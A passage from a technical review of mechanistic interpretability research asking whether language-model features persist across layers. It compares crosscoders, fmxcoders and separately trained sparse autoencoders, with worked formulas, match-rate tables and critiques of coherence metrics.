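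At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. This is a practical disadvantage, but it also indicates how much the layers share. If they shared nothing, the crosscoder would need as many latents as all the SAEs together, and closer to 18 times as much compute.

These comparisons use a loss that penalizes a latent for every layer at which it writes, so they measure how simply the dictionaries describe individual layers. Lindsey and colleagues also compared descriptions of the whole model. For each token, they counted each active crosscoder latent once and added up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. The crosscoder was far sparser by this count for a given reconstruction error. A feature that is present at all 18 layers adds 18 to the SAEs' total but only 1 to the crosscoder's.

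Some of this gain comes from the counting method. But merging 18 latents into one would make the reconstruction worse if the 18 were not active on the same tokens in roughly the same proportions. The result therefore supports the claim that features persist across layers on a given token, at least on average over many tokens and features. It is not evidence that their directions persist, because the crosscoder's decoder vectors can point in a different direction at each layer. The crosscoder would have the same advantage if the model wrote every feature in a new direction at each layer.

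Researchers could in theory find the same redundancy by training separate SAEs and grouping latents that are active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because of the randomness in SAE training. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point often recovers fewer than half of its features. Two SAEs on neighbouring layers could therefore differ a great deal even if the layers had identical features. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it learns all the layers together, although its latents may also vary between training runs.

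### How many layers the latents cover

The length of a latent's decoder vector at a layer indicates how much the latent contributes there. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these lengths across the 18 layers for 50 randomly chosen latents, which they describe as representative of the whole dictionary. They scaled each latent's curve to a maximum of 1.

Most latents peaked at one layer and weakened toward earlier and later layers. In some cases the length dropped suddenly, which suggests a feature confined to a few layers. More often it fell gradually, and many latents kept a substantial length across most or all of the model. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how many layers a latent spans on average, or how many latents span, for example, at least half the layers.

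Dilution alone can cause the gradual decline after the peak, even if no layer removes the feature. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations, so the decoder length measures a feature's size relative to the stream and falls as the stream grows. At the growth rate of GPT-2 XL, the decoder length of a feature that no block altered would fall to 64% of its peak after ten layers. The sparsity penalty would make the decline look steeper, since it subtracts a fixed amount at every layer and sets the weakest contributions to zero. If a latent's decoder length stays level while the stream grows, whatever the latent represents must also be growing, so some blocks probably keep adding to it.

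Dilution can only weaken an unchanged feature, so it can't explain the rise before the peak. That rise may come from cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly. Each block adds to the same stream, so two successive layers work almost like parallel branches, except that the later one can also use the earlier one's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step between layers. For example, layers 6 and 7 might each write half of a feature. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce the whole feature and the next amplify it, and they think telling the two cases apart would require analyzing the circuits, because the decoder lengths would look the same.

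Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, so each latent had 30 decoder lengths, one per layer. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the latents' length profiles as sums of a few basic profiles. With four basic profiles, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The other two covered middle layers, one in the smallest model and one in the two larger models. This suggests that latents tend to stay within a broad stage of processing. But the user chooses how many profiles the method returns, and four profiles cannot show how many latents cross from one stage to the next.

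Decoder lengths can also mislead about how widely a feature spreads. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare language from different historical periods, warns that decoder lengths can make a latent look more period-specific than it is if training suppresses a shared direction in one period or splits one mechanism among several latents. Across layers, similarly, a persistent feature could appear as several narrow latents. Decoder lengths can also overstate a feature's spread, since a latent may write to many layers while depending on very few. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that latents in standard crosscoders depend on only two layers on average.

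### How far the directions turn

Lindsey and colleagues next compared each latent's decoder directions across layers, choosing three latents to illustrate the range of behaviour. The first latent's direction drifts over about as many layers as its decoder length takes to fall. The second keeps a fairly stable direction wherever its decoder length is appreciable, as one would expect if the model simply passed the feature along. The third is present throughout the model, but its direction changes rapidly.

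Lindsey and colleagues also show 36 randomly chosen latents. Most have directions that are much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drift substantially, even between layers where the decoder vector stays long. The amount of drift varies widely between latents. They describe these results in words and plots but don't report the average similarity for a given distance between layers.

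Small turns between neighbouring layers can add up to a pattern like this. Suppose a latent's directions at neighbouring layers have a similarity of 0.95, and each turn is perpendicular to all earlier ones. After ten layers, the similarity to the starting direction is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. After 17 layers, from one end of the model to the other, it is about 0.42, an angle of 65 degrees. That is still far above chance, but a dictionary with fixed directions would probably need more than one latent for this feature.

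The drift across layers probably reflects something in the model rather than the method. A crosscoder fits each layer's direction separately, and nothing in the loss rewards keeping them alike, so the method could be causing the drift, but another experiment in the same note makes this less likely. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the same layer of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The directions for the two models were just as free to differ, yet almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions. The exceptions were a few thousand latents with very low or even negative similarity. This suggests that crosscoders tend to learn similar directions when the underlying directions are nearly the same.

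It is less clear why a latent's decoder direction changes across layers. The direction represents everything at a layer that varies with the latent's activation, including anything that later blocks add in response to the original feature. Suppose a feature has length 1 at layer 5 and no later block removes any of it. If a block at layer 8 adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 whenever the feature is present, the decoder direction at later layers will point halfway between the two. Its cosine similarity to the layer 5 direction will be 0.71, even though the original vector is intact. If the block instead removed half of the original vector and added a perpendicular vector of length 0.5, the similarity would also be 0.71. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much of the later vector lies along the original direction, in the stream's own units, which cosine similarity leaves out.

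In both cases a block has written something that depends on the feature. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion that residual connections do not simply pass these features along unchanged. They also trained a smaller crosscoder on the stream before an MLP block and on the block's output, and the results led them to suggest that MLP blocks relay many features along a different axis.

Latents in the multi-layer SAE are often active at only one layer for a given token, and the two likely reasons were drift and competition between latents. The crosscoder results show that drift is common enough to explain part of the effect, at least in one model. They do not rule out competition, and they cannot show how much each contributes, because each crosscoder latent has only one activation per token.

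### Narrower windows and one-way reading

A full crosscoder takes a lot of compute, so Lindsey and colleagues tried restricting each latent to reading from and writing to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. Setting $K = 1$ gives a set of separate SAEs, and $K = 18$ gives the full crosscoder. They hoped a moderate window would provide most of the benefit with less compute.

The loss changed almost linearly as the window widened from one layer to all 18. If most features lasted about five layers, widening the window should have helped a good deal up to around five layers and much less after that, but the results showed no such bend. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. The near-linear change agrees with the decoder lengths, which show narrow and wide latents side by side, and does not support the idea that features have a typical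 span. The test is fairly blunt, however, because the dictionary can cover a feature wider than the window with two or three latents in a row. The loss then increases only a little, so any bend would be hard to see.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested "weakly causal" crosscoders, in which each latent reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. For a given amount of compute, these did slightly worse than separate SAEs and slightly better than the full crosscoder. For a given number of latents, they did worse than the full crosscoder by a factor of three to four. Lindsey and colleagues say that a more efficient implementation than their simple one might make the weakly causal version use less compute than separate SAEs.

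| Dictionary | Layers a latent reads | Layers a latent reconstructs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | One | The same one | Least compute for a given loss, but many more latents than a full crosscoder |
| Windowed crosscoder | $K$ neighbouring layers | The same $K$ | Loss changes almost linearly with $K$ |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One | That layer and all later ones | Compute between separate SAEs and a full crosscoder, with three to four times as many latents as the latter |
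| Full acausal crosscoder | All | All | Fewest latents for a given loss, at about twice the compute of separate SAEs |

One likely reason that weakly causal crosscoders need more latents is that many features build up over several layers. The activation of a latent that reads at layer 5 cannot reflect what layers 6 to 8 add from other sources, so the dictionary needs more latents to represent the finished feature.

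A crosscoder whose latents each read from only one layer has a clear advantage over an acausal one for studying persistence. If a latent reads from layer 5 and has a long decoder vector at layer 12, then the content of layer 5 predicts part of layer 12 on the same token. An acausal latent with the same decoder vectors might have got most of its activation from layer 12 itself. Even so, the prediction doesn't prove that the feature stayed in place, because a later block could have removed it and written it again.

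Decoder vectors mean something different in cross-layer transcoders, a related design. The latents also read from the stream at one layer, but they predict the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and later ones. A long decoder vector at layer 12 means that the MLP block there adds something related to the feature. A feature that persisted perfectly in the stream from layer 5, without any further additions, would therefore have no decoder vector at layer 12.

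### Later crosscoders

Most later work with crosscoders has compared things other than layers. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) studies features found in only one of two models, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows features through successive snapshots of a model in training.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses an acausal crosscoder on a whole model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 latents, twice the width of the stream, and covers 17 points before and after the attention and MLP blocks. The study measured how features affect one another within MLP blocks, not how long they last, but one of its results matters for inferring persistence from decoder lengths. It replaced real activations with crosscoder reconstructions and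 scored how much of the model's performance survived. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means as much damage as setting that layer's MLP activations to zero. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

A crosscoder can thus describe early layers well and late layers poorly, so a latent may seem to fade with depth only because the description gets worse. The dictionary in this study was small for so many points, so larger dictionaries may have less of this problem. Lindsey and colleagues summed the loss over all layers when they compared dictionaries, so their comparison does not show whether their crosscoder also became less accurate with depth.

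*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Google, includes the largest public set of crosscoders. They are weakly causal and were released for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They have between about 64,000 and 1 million latents and cover only four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. In the largest model, neighbouring covered layers are 9 to 15 layers apart. The crosscoders can therefore show whether a latent is useful at widely separated depths, but not where between them its direction changes.

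To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer dictionaries from SAEs already trained on single layers. When they simply combined latents from different layers, many were redundant because they represented more or less the same concept. They therefore selected latents from the earliest layer to the latest, and for each one they excluded the latents in later layers whose encoder directions best matched its decoder direction. The redundancy is informal evidence that separately trained SAEs find some of the same features at different depths, but McDougall and colleagues do not say how many latents were redundant. The selection order tends to assign a shared concept to the earliest layer where an SAE found it, so the layer a latent reads from is not independent evidence of where the feature begins.

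The crosscoder's decoder vectors changed during training but remained fairly similar to these starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already good approximations of what the crosscoder needed to learn. They do not report how many of the four layers a typical latent covers or how much its direction changes between them. Their open problems include whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers and how multi-layer dictionaries could help answer this.

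## Does a crosscoder feature draw on many layers or only one or two?

The evidence that crosscoder latents span many layers comes mostly from their decoder vectors. The encoder determines which layers a latent's activation depends on, and these can be far fewer. In *fmxcoders*, Andreas Demou and colleagues found that latents in a standard crosscoder write to nearly every layer but depend on only about two. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. This is a serious objection to measuring persistence by the lengths of decoder vectors, but a much weaker one to persistence itself, because a latent can detect a long-lasting feature by reading a single layer.

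### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Demou and colleagues use two scores, each of which divides a total over layers by the largest value at any one layer. For norm coherence, the value at each layer is the length of the latent's decoder vector there:

$$c_i^{n} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert w_i^\ell\rVert_2}{\max_\ell \lVert w_i^\ell\rVert_2}$$

The score is 1 if the latent writes to only one layer, and it equals the number of layers, $L$, if the latent's decoder vectors all have the same length.

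Functional coherence requires an intervention on the crosscoder's input. They set one layer's vector to zero, leave the others as they are, run the encoder again and record how much the latent's activation changes. If $z_i(x)$ is the normal activation and $z_i(M_\ell x)$ the activation without layer $\ell$, then

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell x)}{z_i(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c_i^{f} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

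where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This score also runs from 1 to $L$.

The latent in the earlier example gets 1.2 from layer 3, 0.9 from layer 4 and −0.3 from layer 5, with a bias of −0.5, so its activation is 1.3. Without layer 3 the activation falls to 0.1, a change of 92%. Without layer 4 it falls to 0.4, a change of 69%, and without layer 5 it rises to 1.6, a change of 23%. The changes add up to 185%, and dividing by the largest, 92%, gives a functional coherence of 2.0. The latent reads three layers, so the score is not a count of layers. A latent with one dominant layer and seven others that each matter a seventh as much would also score 2.

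### The gap between the two scores

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and covered eight consecutive layers from the middle of the model, which is a third of the layers in each Pythia model. They enforced sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents varied by token and averaged 64.

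In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. In examples from one of the modified crosscoders trained on Gemma, norm coherence ranged only from 5.5 to 7.4 while functional coherence ranged from 1.0 to 7.1, so decoder lengths are almost no guide to how many layers a latent depends on.

The exact value of 2 is somewhat uncertain, because setting a layer to zero removes more than the feature. Suppose layer 10 contributes 10 units to a latent on every token, plus 1 more when the feature is present, and a bias of −10 cancels the constant part. Zeroing layer 10 switches the latent off, but it would do so even if another layer had supplied the extra unit. Replacing the layer's vector with its average over many tokens would avoid this problem. The published formula also averages over all tokens, including those on which the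 latent is inactive. If zeroing a layer switches the latent on for even a few of these, dividing by $\epsilon$ ($10^{-8}$) produces values so large that they would dominate the average. Demou and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such tokens.

### Why latents might settle on a few layers

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard crosscoder. First, it has a separate encoder and decoder matrix for every layer, and nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another. Because the loss sums the errors at each layer, moving a latent's weights between layers doesn't change the loss as long as the reconstructions stay the same. Second, the loss doesn't penalize a latent for depending on a single layer.

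Their modified design, the factorized masked crosscoder or fmxcoder, changes both. The encoder of the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M has about 134 million independent weights, one for each combination of stream dimension $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$. The fmxcoder computes each of these weights from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell)$$

Here $A_j$ is the matrix for stream dimension $j$, $B_i$ for latent $i$ and $C_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The total number of weights stays about the same, but nearly all of them are now in the latent matrices. All latents share the eight layer matrices, which contain only 1,512 numbers in total, so an update to one of these matrices changes every latent's encoder weights for that layer. The decoder has the same structure.

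The second change is random layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a small chance, usually 5%, of being set to zero on each token, and the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight original vectors. A latent that reads only one layer therefore loses its entire activation on 5% of tokens, while a latent that reads all eight equally loses an eighth of its activation for each missing layer. If nothing else compensates, the expected squared error is 5% of the squared activation for the first latent and about 0.8% for the second.

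Factorisation and masking together roughly doubled average functional coherence. Factorisation alone left it near 2, and Demou and colleagues report a gain only when it is combined with masking. They argue that in a standard crosscoder, masking can adjust the weights of layers a latent already uses but cannot easily bring in new ones. A possible explanation is that a latent whose only layer is masked falls to zero, and an inactive latent gets no training signal on that token. With shared layer matrices, updates from other latents could still change how it reads the remaining layers.

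### Better latents without wider reading

The modified crosscoders were also better dictionaries by other measures. Demou and colleagues tested them on six text classification tasks, including language, news topic and the sentiment of product reviews. For each task they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and calculated its F1 score on new examples. Each cell in the table gives the mean squared reconstruction error (lower is better), then the average F1 score in per cent.

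| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

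The standard crosscoder had the highest reconstruction error on every model, and on three of the four its best latents classified text much worse than those of separate SAEs. Factorisation raised the F1 score by 11 to 31 points, and adding masking then lowered it by 5 to 9 points. The factorised crosscoder without masking therefore had the most useful single latents, even though they still depended on about two layers, at least on Pythia-410M. This suggests that the standard crosscoder's latents were probably not poor classifiers because they read too few layers.

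Demou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it classed 3 to 13 times as many latents as having a clear shared meaning in the masked fmxcoder as in the standard crosscoder. This seems to favour features drawing on many layers, but the two dictionaries differ in factorisation as well as masking, and without a count for the unmasked fmxcoder we can't tell which change was responsible. Demou and colleagues trained each variant only once per model, so small differences in any of these results could be due to chance. The large gap between the standard and factorised crosscoders is less likely to be, because it appears on all four models.

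### A feature at eight layers can have a score of 1

A feature that persists perfectly can have high or low functional coherence, depending on how the encoder weights the layers. Suppose a feature has strength 2 at all eight layers whenever it is present. If the encoder gives every layer a weight of 1/8, each layer contributes 0.25 and the latent's activation is 2. Removing any one layer lowers the activation by 12.5%, to 1.75. Because this change is the same for every layer, functional coherence is 8. If the encoder instead gives layer 5 a weight of 1 and every other layer a weight of 0, the activation is again 2. Removing layer 5 lowers it to 0, while removing any other layer has no effect, so functional coherence is 1.

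Both encoders produce the same activation on every token. With the same decoder, they also produce the same reconstructions and loss, and both have a norm coherence of 8 if the decoder vectors are equally long. Functional coherence distinguishes them only because it measures what the latent reads, and it cannot show where the feature is present. Latents in the weakly causal crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues tried always have a functional coherence of 1, yet they are better evidence of persistence than acausal latents.

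Neuroimaging researchers run into the same problem when they train classifiers on brain data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* notes that a classifier's weights may reflect correlations among its inputs instead of the true sources of the signal. The study uses a correction from earlier work by Haufe and colleagues,

$$a = \Sigma_X\, w$$

where $w$ is the vector of weights and $\Sigma_X$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a linear readout, each entry of $a$ measures how strongly one input varies with the output, whether or not the readout uses that input. In the eight-layer example, the two encoders have completely different weights but give the same $a$, with equal values at all eight layers. A crosscoder latent is not quite linear, but researchers could still calculate the covariance between its activation and each layer's vector. That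 would be closer to a measure of where the feature is than either coherence score.

The low scores may still reflect something about the model. If all eight layers carried the same vector, their encoder weights would receive identical updates in training, and latents would tend to read all eight about equally. A score near 2 suggests that the layers differ in a way that affects the encoder. The feature could be stronger at one layer, or easier to separate from other features there. Demou and colleagues do not mention rescaling the layers to a common size, so a layer could also dominate just because its vectors are longer.

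Their own masking experiments suggest that neighbouring layers do contain much of the same information. When they raised the masking probability in steps from 0 to 10% on Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, while reconstruction error increased by only about 5%. If the features had been confined to one or two layers, forcing the crosscoder to rely on more of them should have increased the error much more. However, this compares whole dictionaries, which may contain different latents. The average F1 score also fell by up to 14 points as masking increased, so some useful latents that depended on a single layer may have been lost.

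### What a long decoder vector shows

High norm coherence is also weak evidence of persistence, because part of it could be left over from the start of training. Demou and colleagues started from random weights with the same variance at every layer, and random vectors in 1,024 dimensions all have nearly the same length. A latent for Pythia-410M therefore has a norm coherence of about 7.8 before training. Training shortens decoder vectors that make the reconstruction worse, but a latent that rarely fires gets few updates, so its norm coherence may stay high.

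Even when training has produced the long vectors, they show only that the latent's activation helps to predict each layer. A different feature may have replaced the original one between layers, as in the example of month names. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a related failure in cross-layer transcoders, using a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones, which matches the model's behaviour but omits the intermediate steps.

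Decoder lengths also depend on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. The loss that Demou and colleagues used does not penalise decoder length. Lindsey and colleagues did penalise it, so the gap between the two coherence scores may be smaller in their crosscoder. But their penalty acts on the decoder and does not push the encoder to use more layers, so functional coherence could be just as low, though neither study tests this.

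The penalty also creates a problem, which researchers have studied in crosscoders that compare two models at the same layer. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that summing the decoder lengths encourages latents to write to only one model, while a penalty on the joint length does not produce such latents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, checked whether these latents were truly specific to one model. With the summed penalty, a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 latents with almost no decoder length for the base model. For each one, they tested how well its direction in the chat model, multiplied by the best single factor, could explain activations in the base model. Most did not qualify as specific to the chat model.

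Minder and colleagues identify two ways a latent's decoder vector for the base model can be zero even though that model represents the concept. The penalty can shrink the weaker of the two decoder vectors to zero, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction error. Or the crosscoder can represent the concept in the base model with other latents. Both could also happen between layers, so when a latent's decoder vector is zero at layer 12 in a crosscoder with this penalty, the feature may still be there.

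With BatchTopK, the relative decoder lengths in the same experiment agreed much better with the direct test. In crosscoders like those of Demou and colleagues, a very short decoder vector is therefore a more reliable sign that a feature is absent, but this doesn't show that a long vector represents the same feature at every layer. Researchers would have to modify the direct test to use it on layers, because it checks whether the latent's direction from one model appears in the other model's activations. A feature whose direction drifts with depth would fail that test even if it were present at both layers.

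## Do separately trained dictionaries at neighbouring layers contain the same features?

A crosscoder trains on all layers together, so its training can merge features that are separate in the model. Separate SAEs avoid this problem. If an SAE trained only on layer 12 and another trained only on layer 13 contain nearly the same latent, both layers probably represent the same feature. A missing counterpart is weaker evidence that the layers represent different features, because two SAEs often learn different latents even from the same layer.

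In GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, most latents have at least a loosely similar counterpart in the next layer. The exceptions are from layer 0 to layer 1 in both models and from layer 1 to layer 2 in Gemma. Between later layers, the reported share of latents with a counterpart ranges from about 20% to more than 95%, depending on the model, the layers and how strict the criterion is.

### Ways of pairing latents

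The simplest method pairs each latent at one layer with its nearest neighbour at the next layer, meaning the latent with the most similar decoder direction. The two count as a match if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. Several latents can have the same nearest neighbour.

One-to-one assignment pairs all latents at once, so that each has exactly one partner and the total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with C and 0.6 with D, while latent B has 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. C is the nearest neighbour of both A and B. One-to-one assignment pairs A with D and B with C, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, so A is not paired with its nearest neighbour. The method also gives every latent a partner, even if its feature ended at the layer below, so a pair is evidence of persistence only if its similarity is high.

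Researchers can also run text through the model and pair latents whose activations rise and fall together on the same tokens. Unlike comparing decoder vectors, which tests whether a feature's direction persists, this method tests whether the feature persists on a token, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers.

### How similar would the best match be by chance?

In $d$ dimensions, the largest of $n$ random cosine similarities is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ times their typical spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$:

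$$\text{best match by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

This formula gives 0.16 for a dictionary of 24,576 latents in GPT-2 small and 0.09 for one of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B. It slightly overestimates the average best match, which would be nearer 0.15 and 0.08 respectively.

The true baseline similarity is higher than random directions would give, because decoder directions cluster in the parts of the space that the model uses most, and latents for related concepts resemble each other. In the multi-layer SAE for GPT-2 small, latents had an average similarity of 0.26 to their closest neighbour in the same dictionary. A match of 0.3 between layers is therefore far above what random directions would produce, but only slightly above the similarity between the closest latents within one dictionary.

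### How well do two dictionaries for the same layer agree?

Two separately trained SAEs would not match completely even if every feature persisted perfectly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much two SAEs differ when only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, changes. They trained both SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

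Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared between the two SAEs. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one assignment made almost no difference. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

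Cross-layer match rates therefore understate persistence. Suppose the model passed every feature unchanged from one layer to the next, and researchers trained an SAE on each layer with a different seed. By the same criterion, only about 42% of the latents would match. A measured rate of 30% would then be about 71% of the rate expected under perfect persistence. This correction is rough, because the latents that reappear across seeds may also be the ones most likely to persist across layers.

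The ceiling also varies with the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds when SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and more agreement after longer training. Agreement was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of latents in common. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed at layers 2, 6 and 10, even though the seed also changed the text samples.

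Counting matched latents may exaggerate how much two dictionaries differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAE's performance at reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms in the text. If the same holds between layers, the matched latents could account for well over half of a dictionary's performance on these measures even at a match rate of 50%.

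### One-to-one matching in Gemma 2

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched SAE latents one-to-one between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE Match, needs only the SAEs' weights, not text. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, with about 16,000 latents at each of the model's 26 layers.

In these SAEs, each latent has a learned threshold $\theta$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The thresholds tend to grow with depth, as the residual stream does, while the decoder vectors all have length 1. SAE Match moves this difference in scale into the weights, a step called folding. For a latent with encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$,

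$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

with the encoder bias also divided by $\theta_i$. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder vectors now have lengths that reflect the scale of their layer. SAE Match then looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared error between partners. For one pair of decoder vectors, the error is

$$\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta_j d_j \rVert^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

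The sum of the squared thresholds is the same however the method pairs the latents. For the decoder vectors, minimising the error is therefore the same as maximising the sum of $\theta_i\theta_j\cos(d_i,d_j)$, in which latents with high thresholds count most. The main method also compares encoder weights. Using only decoder weights worked about as well, but using only encoder weights worked badly.

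The error of a single pair is harder to interpret. Two latents with identical directions and thresholds of 2 and 3 have an error of 1. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and thresholds of 2 have an error of 0.8, so the second pair looks like the better match even though its directions differ by 26 degrees.

To check whether partners had the same meaning, Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare machine-written descriptions of the latents from Neuronpedia, a public website. It labelled each pair SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT, producing about 1,600 labels per experiment. It judged partners similar more often when folding was used, and when their squared error was lower.

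The share of SAME verdicts was near zero in the early layers and began to rise only after layer 10. The probability that paired latents were active together followed a similar curve but stayed above zero in the early layers.

### Why do the early layers match so badly?

Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the uneven sparsity of the early SAEs. The average number of active latents per token from layer 0 to layer 5 is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. If one dictionary uses 125 latents for a token and the next uses 68, many of the 125 cannot have an active match. When they chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations considerably better.

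Uneven sparsity can explain only part of the problem. Between layers 5 and 10, the average rises smoothly from 68 to 77, yet SAME verdicts remain rare until about layer 10. The test using SAEs with more even sparsity measured how well the matched latents reconstructed activations, not whether their meanings agreed. They also suggest that early latents more often respond to several unrelated things, so a short description captures them poorly. SAEs trained with different seeds also agree less in early layers, at least in the models Paulo and Belrose tested, so some of the missing matches may come from SAE training rather than a change in the model.

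Balagansky and colleagues also tested skipping a layer of the model. They encoded the stream at layer $t$, passed each latent's value to its partner at layer $t+1$, and decoded these values with the SAE for layer $t+1$. After layer 10, this raised the model's loss only slightly. However, simply using the layer $t$ SAE's reconstruction as the stream at layer $t+1$ worked about as well in later layers, and better in early ones. The test therefore confirms that neighbouring streams are similar, but adds little evidence that the partners are the same features.

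Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. Latent 500 at layer 12 and latent 500 at layer 13 could therefore have begun training with the same weights, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of SAE Match probably depend on this. Balagansky and colleagues got a high squared error when they paired latents by number, so most latents must have moved well away from the one with the same number, and the shared start can't explain everything. It could still have led the SAEs to similar solutions. Retraining the SAE at one of the two layers with a new seed would test this directly.

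### Match rates at a similarity of 0.3

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied latents that respond to a single word, but they also tracked all latents between neighbouring layers. They used public SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer, and Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as unmatched if its decoder similarity to every latent at the next layer was below 0.3. The table also gives their score for how well the main subspaces of the two layers' dictionaries align.

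| Step | GPT-2 small: unmatched | GPT-2 small: subspace alignment | Gemma 2 2B: unmatched | Gemma 2 2B: subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 0.26 | 82.8% | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 0.95 | 51.9% | 0.36 |
| Later steps | 30–40% | 0.92–0.96 | Under 5% | 0.34–0.51 |

Both models change most between layers 0 and 1. Cho and colleagues attribute this to layer 0 encoding which token is present, before attention brings in information from other tokens. The dictionaries alone probably don't explain the low match rate. The GPT-2 SAEs used ReLU, and in earlier work ReLU SAEs matched well across seeds. The Gemma SAEs all used the same seed, which should have made matches easier to find.

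The later rates need more caution because 0.3 is a lenient threshold. At this similarity, only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Cho and colleagues describe the threshold as three times the mean similarity of random pairs, which puts that mean at about 0.1. If the similarities of random pairs varied around 0.1 as much as those of random directions vary around zero, the highest of 24,576 would average about 0.25. Some of the matches just above 0.3 could then be coincidences.

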